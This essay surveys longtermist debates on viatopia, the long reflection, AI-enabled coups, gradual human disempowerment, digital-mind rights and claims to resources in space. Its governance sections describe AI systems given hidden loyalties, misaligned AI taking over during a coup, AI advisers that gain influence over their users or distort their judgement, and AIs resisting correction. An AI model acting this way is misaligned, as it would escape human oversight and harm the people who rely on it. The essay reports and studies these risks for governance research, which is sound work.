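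Commenters disagreed about what history shows. Nick Laing listed abolition, women's suffrage and treaties against poison gas as deliberate improvements, most of which came from campaigns for specific changes in law or culture. He was sceptical of less direct methods. These examples show that people can improve the next century or two, but none is old enough to show that such improvements last for millennia.

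In Tremlett's symposium, MacAskill was more hopeful. He argued that when people have barely explored an area, they should give some weight to the possibility that it is tractable. Work on better futures also covers many problems, and it would be surprising if all of them were intractable. These are good reasons to fund exploratory research, but much weaker reasons to fund large-scale campaigns, especially if some of them might backfire.

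### Cluelessness

Manheim's worry about interventions that help in some futures and harm in others is part of a wider problem that philosophers call cluelessness. Nearly every action has unpredictable effects far into the future. If these are equally likely to be good or bad, people can ignore them. The difficult cases have serious reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. Suppose an action makes the future better by 1 with probability p, and otherwise makes it worse by 1. Its expected value is 2p − 1. If the evidence only narrows p to between 0.4 and 0.6, the expected value lies between −0.2 and +0.2, and people can't use it to decide whether to act.

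Jim Buhler thinks this problem extends to preventing extinction. In *Optimistic Longtermism and Suspicious Judgment Calls* (2025), he considers the view that people can improve the far future by reducing existential risk or by steering towards "bigger futures". Reaching that conclusion requires weighing considerations about aliens, suffering and much else, including some that nobody has thought of. Two well-informed experts could agree on every argument and still disagree about how to weigh them.

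Buhler then asks why longtermists' intuitions favour survival. Evolution may have favoured people who liked the idea of having many descendants, whether or not a larger future is better. If that explains the intuitions, they are poor evidence. He concludes only that longtermists should defend the reliability of their judgement, and doesn't claim that extinction would be good or that his argument is strong.

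One commenter replied that such evolutionary stories are too easy to invent. Pessimism about the distant future might equally have helped our ancestors, if it made them concentrate on their own families. Many people also don't think creating happy lives is good in itself, which would be surprising if evolution had strongly favoured the opposite belief.

The philosopher Richard Chappell objected to Buhler's standard. All reasoning starts from judgements people can't independently verify, he argued, so rejecting every such judgement would leave them with no beliefs. He also argued that evolution disposes us to think pain is bad, but that doesn't make us doubt it. He considered "it would be bad if everyone died" a sensible starting point that a speculative story about evolution shouldn't overturn. Another commenter answered that a judgement about welfare across the cosmos is far more ambitious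 than everyday judgements, and that an estimate more precise than the evidence supports is arbitrary.

Chappell's defence supports work to prevent extinction better than it supports most work on better futures. Many people start from the view that it would be bad if everyone died, but there is no equally common starting point on who should own distant galaxies or how many votes a digital mind should have. In Tremlett's symposium, John offered the deliberately cynical view that trajectory changes are "longterm power grabs by people with a certain set of values".

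Even so, preventing extinction isn't good on every moral view. Michael St Jules, an independent researcher who also took part, doesn't think creating happy people makes the world better, but he wants things to go well for anyone who will exist. On his view, preventing extinction saves billions of people alive now, while improving the future could help far more. A participant in the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* argued that our descendants may differ so much from us that we should expect the future to be neutral on average. If so, survival would have no expected value, but making the good futures more likely could still bring large gains.

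MacAskill admits that many of his own proposals may turn out to be misguided or harmful. Brobin, in *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, expects many to have no effect, but expects the proposals to help on average if early choices last. Whether they help on average depends on how often they backfire. An intervention with a 10% chance of improving the future and a 1% chance of doing equal damage would still be worthwhile even if the estimates were somewhat wrong. If the chances are 10% and 9%, a small error is enough to make it harmful, and lock-in would make the damage permanent too.

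## Viatopia and rival accounts of what to aim for

One way to avoid making a mistake permanent is to leave the biggest decisions to people who will understand them better, and to help put them in a good position to decide. MacAskill favours this approach because he doesn't think anyone alive knows what the best future looks like. In *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, MacAskill (2026) points out that many of the ideal societies confidently described by Plato and later writers now look dystopian. If he and Moorhouse are right that most plausible moral views are fussy, following a blueprint with one serious error could lose most of the future's value.

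He also thinks that AI will create many huge problems at once, and that people need something to aim for so they can decide which to deal with first. He therefore proposes an intermediate target called viatopia, meaning "by way of this place".

### What counts as a viatopia?

When he launched *Better Futures* in August 2025, MacAskill described viatopia as a state of the world from which society can guide itself to a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. He thought it would plausibly have four features:

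- Existential risk is very low.
- Many different moral views can flourish.
- Many possible futures are still open.
- People make major decisions through thoughtful, reflective processes.

His January 2026 essay defines a viatopia more exactly, as a society whose expected value is at least 50% of the value of a guaranteed best feasible future. The probabilities are those a highly intelligent, well-informed observer would assign, so people could live in a viatopia without knowing it. The table applies this definition to four societies. The first uses the figures from MacAskill and Trammell's main example, and the others are invented.

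| Society | Chance of survival | Value if it survives | Expected value | Viatopia? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's world | 80% | 0.10 | 0.08 | No |
| Safe but complacent | 99% | 0.30 | 0.30 | No |
| Safe and wise | 99% | 0.60 | 0.59 | Yes |
| Reckless but wise | 55% | 0.95 | 0.52 | Yes |

As the last row shows, a reckless society with a 45% chance of catastrophe can be a viatopia if its survivors nearly always do extremely well, so the definition doesn't guarantee the low risk on MacAskill's list. For people who don't think value can be measured numerically, he offers another definition, in which a viatopia has a very high chance of a near-best future and a very low chance of an astronomically bad one. The reckless society fails this test, but so does a society certain to achieve 60% of the best feasible value, which easily passes the first test.

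The January essay also has a longer list of features, which MacAskill calls provisional. It starts from the philosopher John Rawls's idea of primary goods, things that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health and freedom of thought. MacAskill suggests that the equivalents for a whole society include wealth, scientific knowledge and the ability to avoid war. Because these would help a society pursue almost any aim, including a terrible one, the other features on the list matter a great deal. They include people's motivation to reflect on their values, debates in which better arguments win over time, and institutions that nobody can easily overturn.

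### Existential security and the long reflection

In *The Precipice*, Ord proposed that humanity should first reach existential security, then spend a long time reflecting on what it wants, and only then try to achieve its potential. Existential security means that existential risk is low and stays low. MichaelA (2020) quotes Ord's numerical example in *What is existential security?*. If the risk stayed at 1% per century, humanity would last 100 centuries on average, but if it started at 1% and fell by a tenth every century, humanity would have a better than 90% chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe. A society could be this safe and still settle for a future worth 30% of the best, like the complacent society in the table.

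The long reflection is meant to prevent that. People would debate what is best before doing anything irreversible, such as settling other star systems. MacAskill, who promoted the idea with Ord, suggested in 2018 that it might involve 10 billion people and last 10,000 years. He now considers it one possible form of viatopia, and thinks superintelligent AI might make it much shorter.

Hanson (2021), in *'Long reflection' is crazy bad idea*, objected that even ordinary life produces irreversible change, because many small choices add up within a few decades to changes that would be extremely hard to undo. Hanson argued that preventing this for centuries would take much stronger global control than preventing nuclear war or pandemics. People might also come to see their static world as ideal, and if ending it required a strong consensus, a small group could block change forever. Ord wanted only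 minimal binding international rules, which might prevent catastrophes but wouldn't stop the gradual change Hanson describes.

Viatopia avoids much of this objection because it doesn't require a pause. A society can keep changing as long as its prospects remain good. One reader of Forethought's newsletter proposed a viatopia "all the way down", which would never settle on a final answer about how to live. This could satisfy MacAskill's definition, since he judges a society by its whole history rather than by where it ends up. But a society that keeps changing will make some irreversible choices before it has thought them through, so it would help if people could reflect quickly.

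In a 2026 essay for Forethought's newsletter, *ForeWord*, Stefan Torges doubts that people could finish reflecting on their values within months, even with AI's help. He distinguishes learning facts, which AI can speed up enormously, from changing what one values. If an AI simulated thousands of years of someone's reflection and found that they would end up valuing a particular crystal structure above everything else, they still wouldn't value it now, because they wouldn't have had the experiences that would change their mind. The AI also couldn't determine which method of reflection they should trust if different methods gave different answers. Torges allows an exception if moral truths exist and understanding them is enough to make people act on them. Otherwise, he thinks people could finish in months only by handing their decisions to imagined future selves whose values might seem alien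 to them.

If Hanson and Torges are both right, a long reflection requires global control that might become permanent, and a short one requires people to give up much of their say over what they come to value.

### Improving the present step by step

A more modest alternative is to fix the most urgent problems one at a time. The philosopher Karl Popper called this "piecemeal engineering", and the futurist Kevin Kelly calls a similar idea "protopia". A commenter called Simon asked MacAskill for cases where aiming for protopia would lead to different actions than aiming for viatopia, since both seem to involve promoting safety and prosperity.

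MacAskill's main example is the speed of AI development. In a February 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that a protopian, who tackles the clearest problems first, might want superintelligence as soon as possible because it could end disease and poverty. Someone aiming for viatopia might accept a delay to reduce the risk of locking in a terrible future. A utopian might give an AI their favourite moral theory and hand over control. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, pointed out that AI killing everyone soon would also be an urgent problem. MacAskill replied that protopianism gives people no way to say that this risk matters more than the other problems. This seems too strong, because a protopian who cares only about people alive today can still compare deaths from disease with deaths from AI. Protopianism and viatopia differ most when a mistake would mainly harm later generations.

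Simon also suggested that markets could lead to a viatopia if governments prevented monopolies and taxed harmful side effects. Ord replied that economic theory shows that ideal markets reach a point where nobody can gain without someone else losing, not that they maximise welfare. That can be true even when one person has almost everything and eight billion people are miserable. Simon agreed that redistribution would be essential.

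### Two hard cases

A society could be stable and peaceful, tolerate every moral view and keep all important options open, yet be full of contented people who never examine their values. It would have three of the four features MacAskill listed in 2025, but those options would do little good if nobody thought about how to use them. MacAskill takes this possibility seriously. He told 80,000 Hours that people often accept the arguments for vegetarianism or giving to charity and then do nothing.

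Such a society could still be a viatopia if a minority reflected and could trade with everyone else. MacAskill considers this the most promising route to a near-best future. Whether most people let the minority carry out its plans would then matter more than whether they were thoughtful themselves. MacAskill worries that the majority might ban what the minority values most.

The future might also go well if people could move between communities with different ideals, as in the philosopher Robert Nozick's "meta-utopia". MacAskill has suggested a similar arrangement, in which the best societies win out over time because people choose them. This requires no collective reflection, but it favours societies that attract those who can move, and animals or digital minds might not be able to move.

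Wei Dai, another commenter, doubts that reflection would help much even if people wanted to do it. He argues that people disagree about which arguments are better, and that most lack the ability or the philosophical training to improve their values by thinking. They also adopt moral views partly to gain status, which they can't admit without losing status. Dai thinks society needs a breakthrough in understanding how to do philosophy, one so convincing that everyone accepts it. He expects AI to make the problem worse or not help enough. If he is right, nobody yet knows how to build a society in which people reliably accept the better arguments.

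One hypothetical case is a benevolent government that takes control of the world, eliminates existential risk and promises to consult everyone about the future later. MacAskill says that many people who worry about existential risk favour concentrated power, and he doesn't think they are unreasonable. If many groups could each build a dangerous AI or a bioweapon, it might be safer to have only one group in charge.

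Suppose the future is worth 0.9 if the government keeps its promise and nothing if it doesn't. By MacAskill's numerical definition, this world is a viatopia if the government has at least a 56% chance of keeping its promise. He would put the chance much lower, because he thinks any single ruler probably has the wrong values and might keep them even after reflecting. The people who win total power are also not a random sample, as Stalin, Hitler and Mao show, and they have no equals to challenge their ideas.

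These are good reasons for pessimism, but they are predictions about rulers, so someone more optimistic about dictators could accept MacAskill's definition and call this government a viatopia. David Mathers, a commenter on the January essay, noticed that the essay didn't mention concentrated power or wealth. The definition still allows an objection on principle. Because an outcome includes a society's whole history, people can hold that no future is near-best if someone seized power to create it.

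A government that takes time to reflect may also become harder to remove. In what MacAskill calls lock-in escape velocity, leaders use a short period of security to gain a longer one, and well-meaning rulers could do this too. Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia* suggests that short periods of reflection could likewise extend into longer ones. Much therefore depends on what people make permanent at the start. MacAskill's model is the US Constitutional Convention, where the delegates could have given one family absolute power but instead agreed on procedures that let later generations argue and experiment. A sincere ruler could promise to step down on a fixed date, but someone else would need enough power to enforce the promise.

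### Is it a mistake to aim for a great future?

MacAskill admits that his project can seem "creepily Utopian", and that some twentieth-century utopian movements did extraordinary harm. He replies that viatopia doesn't depend on a narrow picture of the ideal society. This removes one cause of the harm, confidence in a mistaken ideal, but people could still be tempted to excuse terrible acts because the prize is so large. A near-best future for the whole reachable universe is a larger prize than any earlier movement offered.

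Mathers asked why people who are bad at describing utopia should be any better at describing viatopia. MacAskill's analogies in the essay are a teenager who hasn't chosen a career but can still know that a good education will help, and lost travellers who can head for higher ground. Both are convincing because people have seen education and high ground help many times. Nobody has seen a society guide itself to a near-best future, so the features of a viatopia are much more speculative.

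The political philosopher Gerald Gaus raised a different problem in *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016). The nearest improvement to a society may take it further from the ideal. People then have to choose between a fairly reliable gain and progress towards something they understand much less well.

In April 2026, a reader who cited Gaus put a version of this problem to Moorhouse. Moorhouse and MacAskill themselves think near-best futures are hard to reach. The reader argued that if people will probably miss the target whatever they do, they should choose the approach that reliably improves things along the way. He compared society to a ship that people should keep improving instead of steering towards a tiny island.

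Moorhouse found part of this plausible. Centralising power and hoping for a wise ruler might raise the chance of a great future but still be a bad bet. For example, a 10% chance of a future worth 0.9, and a 90% chance of one worth nothing, has an expected value of 0.09, which is worse than a guaranteed 0.2. He sees aiming for great futures as a rule of thumb, much like Maxipok, for finding the actions with the highest expected value. He said people can still think it would be wrong to take a long shot even when it has the highest expected value. He hoped the two aims would lead to similar actions in practice, since concentrated power, for instance, looks bad for both.

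The reader cited Gaus's discussion of cases where the two aims conflict in reply. MacAskill's example of slowing down AI looks like one of them, since a delay would mean deaths that earlier cures could have prevented. It is also his main example of how viatopia differs from step-by-step reform. If Moorhouse is right that the aims are usually compatible, people can pursue viatopia without giving up many nearer benefits, but the concept will also change fewer of their decisions.

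### Should the future stay human?

In the same discussion, Moorhouse described a disagreement that could become more important once the obvious catastrophes have been avoided. Some people think a great future must resemble our world in many ways and keep recognisably human values. To them, a future run by AI might seem empty even if the AI reflected carefully and did nothing that humans would find offensive. Others think the best futures will be radically different and may have different kinds of beings in charge. Moorhouse gave the example of Dan Faggella's "worthy successor", an intelligence so capable and valuable that humanity should be glad to let it take over.

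Commenters on MacAskill's August 2025 post argued about a similar case. One quoted the economist Tyler Cowen asking the philosopher Peter Singer about aliens who might destroy humanity but would be happier on Earth than humans are. Cowen said he knew no utilitarian who would fight on the aliens' side, and Singer replied that Cowen had just met one. Another commenter found this chilling and compared it to excuses for driving Native Americans off their land. A defender of utilitarianism answered that in the example, the aliens' victory is assumed to be better, but in real life it would be almost impossible to be confident of that. The same doubt applies to AI successors, since people may not know whether those AIs feel anything.

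The dispute doesn't depend entirely on AI. Torges expects that humans who had reflected for thousands of years would want to create worlds that people today wouldn't understand or care about. He isn't sure that people today should hand control to those humans, even if they seem wiser.

A viatopia is supposed to leave such questions open until people have thought about them. But its founders would have to decide early whether AIs get any power, which MacAskill lists among the questions a viatopia must answer. Giving digital minds the vote could put them in charge, while giving it only to humans could rule out successors before any worthy ones exist. Moorhouse thinks the two sides might be able to compromise. They could, for example, reserve some regions of space for humans and leave others to their successors. That might satisfy people who want humanity to continue somewhere, but not those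 who want humans to control the whole future.

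## Post-AGI governance: power, digital minds and space

Post-AGI governance is research and policy on how societies should arrange power, rights and resources once AGI exists, including how much power AIs should have. It overlaps with AI safety regulation but has a different purpose. If an army wanted to buy an AI that commands drones, a safety regulator would check that the AI reliably does what its commanders intend. Someone working on post-AGI governance would also want to know who those commanders are, and would object if the AI would obey an order to surround parliament, even though that obedience would satisfy the safety regulator.

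The two aims can also conflict. A single project to build superintelligence wouldn't have to race against careless rivals, but it would make autocracy more likely. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill concludes that this risk weakens the case for a single project.

### Coups without soldiers

A president who wants to cancel an election needs soldiers to obey, officials to keep working, and police to arrest people who object. If enough of them refuse, the attempt fails. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) points out that even totalitarian states have needed people to staff their security forces. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) describes how AI could remove this check by doing the work of soldiers and officials, so that a leader would no longer need their consent.

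Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar are most worried about three developments. Leaders might replace staff who serve an institution with AI systems that are loyal to them personally. Someone who helps build an AI might give it a hidden loyalty, and an army could then deploy it without knowing whom it really served. And a small group, such as the executives of a leading AI company, might have exclusive access to the AI that is best at strategy, cyberattacks or designing weapons.

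*How to Make the Future Better* lists safeguards against all of these. Developers could train AI systems to follow the law and refuse to help with coups, and test them for hidden loyalties. Strong information security could limit what even senior executives can do with the most capable models. Armies could buy AI from several companies, and more than one branch of government could oversee its use. Transparency rules could help outsiders notice problems.

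Buying from several companies makes it less likely that all of the army's systems have hidden loyalties, but more likely that at least one does. If each of three suppliers independently has a 10% chance of selling such a system, the chance that all three do is 0.1%, while the chance that at least one does rises to 27%. The army is therefore safer only if the other systems can stop one that has a hidden loyalty.

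Training AI to refuse illegal orders is also harder than it sounds. After a disputed election, two people might both claim to be president, and a military AI would have to decide which of them to obey. Leaders can change the law before they act, so that their orders are legal. An AI that sometimes overrules its commanders is also harder to control if its own judgement is bad, which is one of the main worries in AI safety.

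A commenter on *AI-Enabled Coups* saw a closer connection between coups and AI takeover. People who attempt a coup with AI have to trust it to seize power for them and can't easily have other humans supervise it, so a coup would give misaligned AI a good opportunity to take over. If this is right, preventing coups also makes AI takeover less likely.

Power could also become concentrated without anyone planning a coup. MacAskill notes that the developers of superintelligence must decide whose instructions it follows when its written principles are unclear. The obvious choice is the project's governing board. If AI soon does 99% of the economy's work, that board could become something like a world government. He prefers a project shared among several democracies, or a single leading country in which several companies share power. Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan could use their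 role in making advanced chips to bargain for a say. He accepts that many such measures could make an international arms race worse.

The most awkward objection to spreading power comes from MacAskill himself. In his and Moorhouse's toy model, the value of the future is the product of several factors, so one bad decision can ruin the whole future. Suppose five groups each decide one issue independently, with a 50% chance of getting it right. The chance that all five get it right is only about 3%. A single ruler with a 20% chance of getting all five issues right, and otherwise getting all five wrong, would offer a better chance of a good outcome, even though the ruler is less likely to be right on each issue.

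MacAskill gives several reasons not to act on this. People who want power are poor judges of whether they would use it well, and may misjudge which other leaders are responsible. They also usually achieve more by working for things that others want too. The example also depends on the ruler's 20%, but MacAskill's pessimism about single rulers suggests a much lower figure.

### Losing control without a coup

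Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control of the future even if nobody tries to take it from them. In their view, economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because people deliberately influence them by voting, going on strike and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems need people to do most of the work. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence matters more than most people realise, because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

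In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of GDP, and about 60% of GDP goes to workers. Companies make what people want because people have money, and most people have money because companies need their labour. If AI does the same work more cheaply, wages will disappear. Companies that insist on human decision-makers will be slower than those that let AI decide, and many will lose out to them.

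People might still get richer. If their spending grew tenfold while the economy grew a thousandfold, they would be much better off than today, but their spending would fall from 70% of the economy to 0.7%, and nearly all production would be for something else. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In a worse case, which they call absolute disempowerment, AI activity drives up the price of land and energy until people struggle to afford basic necessities.

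Governments also depend on their citizens, who pay taxes, serve in the army and mostly obey the law without being forced to. States that live on oil money need their citizens less, and often give them less say. Kulveit and colleagues expect something similar if governments get most of their revenue from AI. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) makes the same comparison and argues that countries should pass taxes on AI before their governments lose the incentive to look after citizens. The comparison doesn't show that this loss is inevitable, since Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one.

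The argument about culture is less familiar. Ideas and customs have always needed human followers, so those that ruined the communities holding them tended to disappear. AI systems could keep producing and spreading harmful ideas even as the people who held them suffered. Kulveit and colleagues give the early example of "Sydney", an emotional and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. People shared its conversations online, and these entered the training data for later models. A few lines of prompting can now produce similar behaviour in other companies' models.

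Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one system to repair another, such as government to fix the economy or voters to fix the government, may only move the problem. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people become dependent on the government just as it stops depending on them. Companies that profit from replacing people can also spend the money on lobbying and advertising that make it easier to replace more of them.

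David Duvenaud, a computer scientist who co-wrote the paper, described the politics in more detail in an August 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin. He expects unemployed people to have plenty of time to protest and little other bargaining power. If the total available for public payments is fixed, one group can gain only at another's expense. Governments that tolerate constant unrest might then fall behind those that restrict civil liberties, whichever party is in power. He puts the chance that much of what humanity values is destroyed by 2100 at 70% to 80%.

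*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence over civilisation and have no realistic way to get it back. Relying heavily on AI doesn't by itself amount to an existential catastrophe, because people often delegate decisions while keeping the ability to change the rules or dismiss whoever is deciding. Kulveit and colleagues therefore need to show that people would lose this ability too.

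### Everyone, or only most people?

The main reply is *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the Alignment Forum. It accepts that most people could lose their power this way but doubts that everyone would. If nobody earns wages, income goes to the owners of capital, and those owners will be human unless AIs acquire property. Humans could have AI advisers invest for them. Even if AIs did earn wages, governments could tax them, and competition from cheap copies might keep the wages low.

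The critic also finds it hard to see how the most powerful people would lose control. A president or chief executive could ask a truthful AI whether their current policies would lead to disaster. The leading countries and AI companies are few enough that their leaders could probably agree on a way to avoid it. The critic guesses that if people solve alignment, a future in which every human is disempowered is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

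Duvenaud replies with examples of people who had wealth and formal authority but lost control. Kings once had absolute power and are now figureheads. English aristocrats owned the land and had the best political connections before the Industrial Revolution, but mostly didn't share in the new wealth it created. The aristocrats are the better example, because English kings lost much of their power through war and revolution, including the execution of Charles I, which looks more like a takeover than a gradual loss of control. But the aristocrats' decline was only relative for a long time, and it doesn't show that the owners of AI would lose control of it.

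Another dispute is over who shapes culture. The critic thinks people with money will buy whatever helps them flourish, and that others will copy those who do well. This assumes that people's tastes are reasonably independent of what AI shows them. If AI produces most of the entertainment, news and conversation people grow up with, it will also influence what they want to buy.

The critic also sees less need to act now, because a coup might be over before anyone can respond, while a gradual process gives people time to understand it and use AI to help stop it. Kulveit and colleagues mostly argue that this help might come too late, since people would have less leverage at each stage. Waiting therefore makes sense only if people can recognise the trend while they still have enough power to reverse it.

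Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, doubts that people would be so passive. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), he objects that gradual scenarios include feedback that makes things worse but omit feedback that would slow the process. People might organise, governments might change course, and fear of advanced AI could cause major conflict before the technology arrives. This omission is a serious gap in any forecast that simply extends current trends, but it is less damaging to Duvenaud's version, in which governments crack down because of widespread protest.

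The critic eventually came up with a version of the scenario that seemed more convincing than expected. In it, about 20 companies compete to build leading AI systems, and many people prefer systems that flatter them and play down long-term risks. Those who worry about the future deploy less AI, so they fall behind. Nobody seizes power, but a growing share of the world's resources goes to things that AIs pursue and people don't value. This requires AI to stay somewhat misaligned for a long time without ever trying to take over. The critic suspects this would be unstable, because people would also have millions of superintelligent AIs work on improving alignment.

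For longtermists, the outcome the critic considers more likely, a world run permanently by a few owners of AI, could also lose most of its potential value. The disagreement matters more for deciding what to do. If the critic is right, solving alignment and preventing extreme concentration of power would deal with most of the danger, whereas Kulveit and colleagues' argument implies that people could do both and still lose control.

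### Measuring the loss of control

By 2026, researchers had begun to describe the process more precisely. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) analyse which groups are large enough to settle a decision. Suppose a committee of five people decides by majority vote. Any of the ten possible groups of three can win a vote. If AI systems take two seats, nine of those ten groups include an AI, and the humans can win on their own only if all three agree.

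Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how many such groups exist, how small they can be and who belongs to them. People can lose power because fewer of them take part, because AIs gain votes, or because AIs choose which options people get to vote on. In the model's final state, one smallest group decides everything. That group could consist of AIs or one dictator, so the same measurements could reveal a coup in progress as well as a gradual loss of power. The model gives people something to monitor but doesn't show that the final state is likely.

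*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models one person who relies on an AI adviser. In each round, the person either follows the advice or does what they would have done anyway. Following it makes them more likely to follow it again, and ignoring it makes them less likely to. An adviser can therefore use its current influence to gain more later. The model is deliberately oversimplified and leaves out people who use advice to make a better plan of their own, such as a driver who sees a suggested turn, guesses there is traffic ahead and takes a third route.

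Evidence from real users is limited, but *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used an automated, privacy-preserving tool to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for ones that might distort a person's view of reality, replace their value judgements, or lead them to act against their values. The most common severe problem, a potential distortion of reality, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. In some milder-looking cases, people repeatedly asked Claude what to write to a romantic partner and apparently sent its messages word for word.

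Among conversations users gave feedback on, the share with moderate or severe problems seemed to rise between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues couldn't determine why, and the kinds of people giving feedback may have changed. Users gave conversations with these problems a thumbs-up more often than average, which is some evidence against the hope that consumers will reliably choose AI that helps them flourish. But the study measured possible effects on individuals, so it can't show whether governments or markets are becoming less responsive to people.

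General figures on AI use can't show this either. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* gives the example of a world where everyone uses AI to write all their code. The programmers might have lost control of their work, or they might be getting more of what they want. The post suggests interviewing people in each field to find out which.

If people rely on AI advice, the AI's character matters. MacAskill compares a president whose advisers have good moral character with one surrounded by yes-men, and would like AI to push back gently when its users are selfish or short-sighted. Good character might help even if AI took over, since an AI that cared somewhat about people might leave them the Earth and do something worthwhile with the rest of space. Ideally, he wants AI that is uncertain about morality and tries to find out what is good, because an AI that reasons in a slightly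 flawed way may correct its mistakes, whereas one with slightly flawed values will probably try to preserve them. He doubts that companies will build this, because they want models to be predictable and uncontroversial. An AI that acts on its own moral conclusions may also resist correction.

### Rights for digital minds

The argument that human owners would keep their wealth depends on AIs not owning much, which may change. MacAskill expects economic pressure to give AI agents some of the legal rights that corporations have, such as the right to own property. At one extreme, people could own digital minds as they own software today; at the other, digital minds could own themselves, sell their labour and vote. He doesn't claim to know what a good society containing both humans and digital minds would look like.

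He wants people to start discussing these questions early because almost all future beings may be digital. He doubts that digital minds will campaign for their own rights, because companies that profit from owning them have a reason to train them not to.

Giving AIs political rights could soon leave humans outnumbered. If a country with 100 million human voters gave the vote to one million AIs, and every AI copied itself once a year, there would be 128 million AI voters after seven years. The country could instead give AIs a fixed minority of the seats in parliament. But the AIs would then be permanently outvoted despite being most of the citizens, even if digital minds matter as much as humans.

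Limited economic rights involve a similar trade-off. An AI that earns money and expects fair treatment has less to gain by rebelling. Having to pay AIs for their work might also slow the fastest phase of AI progress, which would give people more time to make decisions. But MacAskill warns that giving AIs too many rights too early could increase the risk that humans lose control of them. AIs that can save and invest could gradually and legally acquire most of the economy.

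Duvenaud describes a possible outcome in which a few humans are living comfortably on an acre of land when other people, or AIs, point out that the same energy could support millions of digital minds with better lives. Keeping the humans there might start to look selfish. Concern for digital minds could become a reason to push humans aside, particularly if AIs produce most of the moral arguments that people hear. The concern may still be valid, but this risk is a reason to protect some space for humans before the competition starts.

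Others reject AI rights altogether. Pope Leo XIV warned a meeting of AI experts at the Vatican on 30 October 2026 against giving AI systems rights or legal personality, as InfoVaticana's *León XIV advierte sobre la inteligencia artificial* (2026) reported. He said machines are tools, not persons. According to AFPBB News (2026), he wanted the humans who develop AI agents to bear clear responsibility for what the agents do. Newsday's *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race is need for institutional ethical framework* (2026) reported that he thought the most urgent task was to identify international institutions that could put ethical principles for AI into practice.

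The Pope's point about responsibility doesn't depend on whether machines can feel. If an AI were legally responsible for the harm it caused, its developer might escape blame. But legal status doesn't have to work this way. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a corporate form for AI agents, the A-corp, to settle which agent is liable for what. It answers the objection that A-corps would speed up gradual disempowerment by arguing that humans could still vote and regulate AI. That reply won't satisfy anyone who accepts the argument of Kulveit and colleagues, who expect votes to matter less once governments no longer need voters.

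A middle position is to protect AIs from possible suffering without giving them property or votes. Companies could employ staff to work on AI welfare, as Anthropic does, and governments could adopt general principles on it. This avoids most of the danger to human control. It would be enough if digital minds cared only about how they were treated, but not if some had a legitimate claim to run their own lives.

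### Who gets the rest of space?

Space resources could upset the balance of power long before anyone reaches another star, even though almost all the resources that anyone will ever use lie beyond the solar system. A company that captured one millionth of the Sun's output would have about 2,000 times as much energy as all the sunlight reaching Earth. It could outgrow every country without using force.

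MacAskill thinks the likely outcome at present is "seizers keepers", in which whoever arrives first keeps what they find. The United States is already permissive about private companies extracting resources in space. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries to claim the Moon or other celestial bodies, but it is unclear which private uses would break it.

He would prefer to delay large claims. Countries could require international approval for them, or agree on limits that take effect only when the space economy reaches, say, 1% of the size of the Earth's. New space laws could also require international agreement before anyone travels beyond the solar system. This might meet little resistance now, because hardly anyone expects to need such a rule. If delay fails, people will have to decide whether to divide resources equally, whether future generations and digital minds get a share,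 and how many star systems to leave untouched.

It is doubtful that any such agreement would hold. The Outer Space Treaty lets a country withdraw on a year's notice, and a country with far better AI than its rivals might violate it without withdrawing. MacAskill is fairly optimistic about agreements to slow industrial growth on Earth. The United States could promise to build only a certain number of power stations each year, and China could check whether it kept the promise. Repeated dealings like these make cooperation easier, because each country can respond to cheating the following year.

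If the first country to cheat in space gains a thousand times as much energy as everyone else, there may be no later round in which the others can punish it. But rivals would probably notice a large industrial programme in space, and might be able to respond early. A limit on launches or factories near Earth therefore seems easier to enforce than a promise about distant galaxies, which nobody could check for millions of years.

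Timing is another difficulty, because governments consider rapid space settlement extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 30 years and so don't take these proposals seriously. MacAskill expects them to become interested only a few years before it happens. In the meantime, researchers could try to persuade the few specialists in space law that AI might change the timetable. But if AI progress is slower than he expects, rules written decades in advance may not suit the technology they eventually govern.

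### Agreements that expire

MacAskill thinks laws and treaties that expire unless renewed are especially useful where nobody yet knows the right answer, as with AI rights and space resources. They could expire after a fixed number of years. But even a few years might be too long if AI is changing the world every few months, so they could instead expire after computers have done a certain amount of work.

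His historical example is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global communications satellite network. Its founders began with interim agreements. Talks on permanent ones started after five years, and the new agreements took effect four years later. Knowing that the first terms were temporary helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. But between the two sets of agreements, members had time to learn from experience, and none became overwhelmingly powerful.

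A temporary agreement can favour whoever is strongest when it expires. Suppose two countries agree to share the solar system equally for 20 years, and by the end one of them owns nearly all the robots in space. That country would have little reason to renew the deal. The two countries also have to agree in advance what happens if they don't renew it. If all claims become void, they may hold back, but if everyone keeps what they have, they will grab as much as they can before the deadline.

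Some decisions are hard to reverse even when the law allows it. If AIs had owned property and voted for 20 years, taking those rights away might be cruel, and the AIs could be powerful enough to prevent it. If people had owned AIs for 20 years, many owners would depend on the income and resist any change. A temporary law keeps such decisions reversible only if people also limit how much power and dependence build up under it before it expires.

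### Reasons that don't depend on the far future

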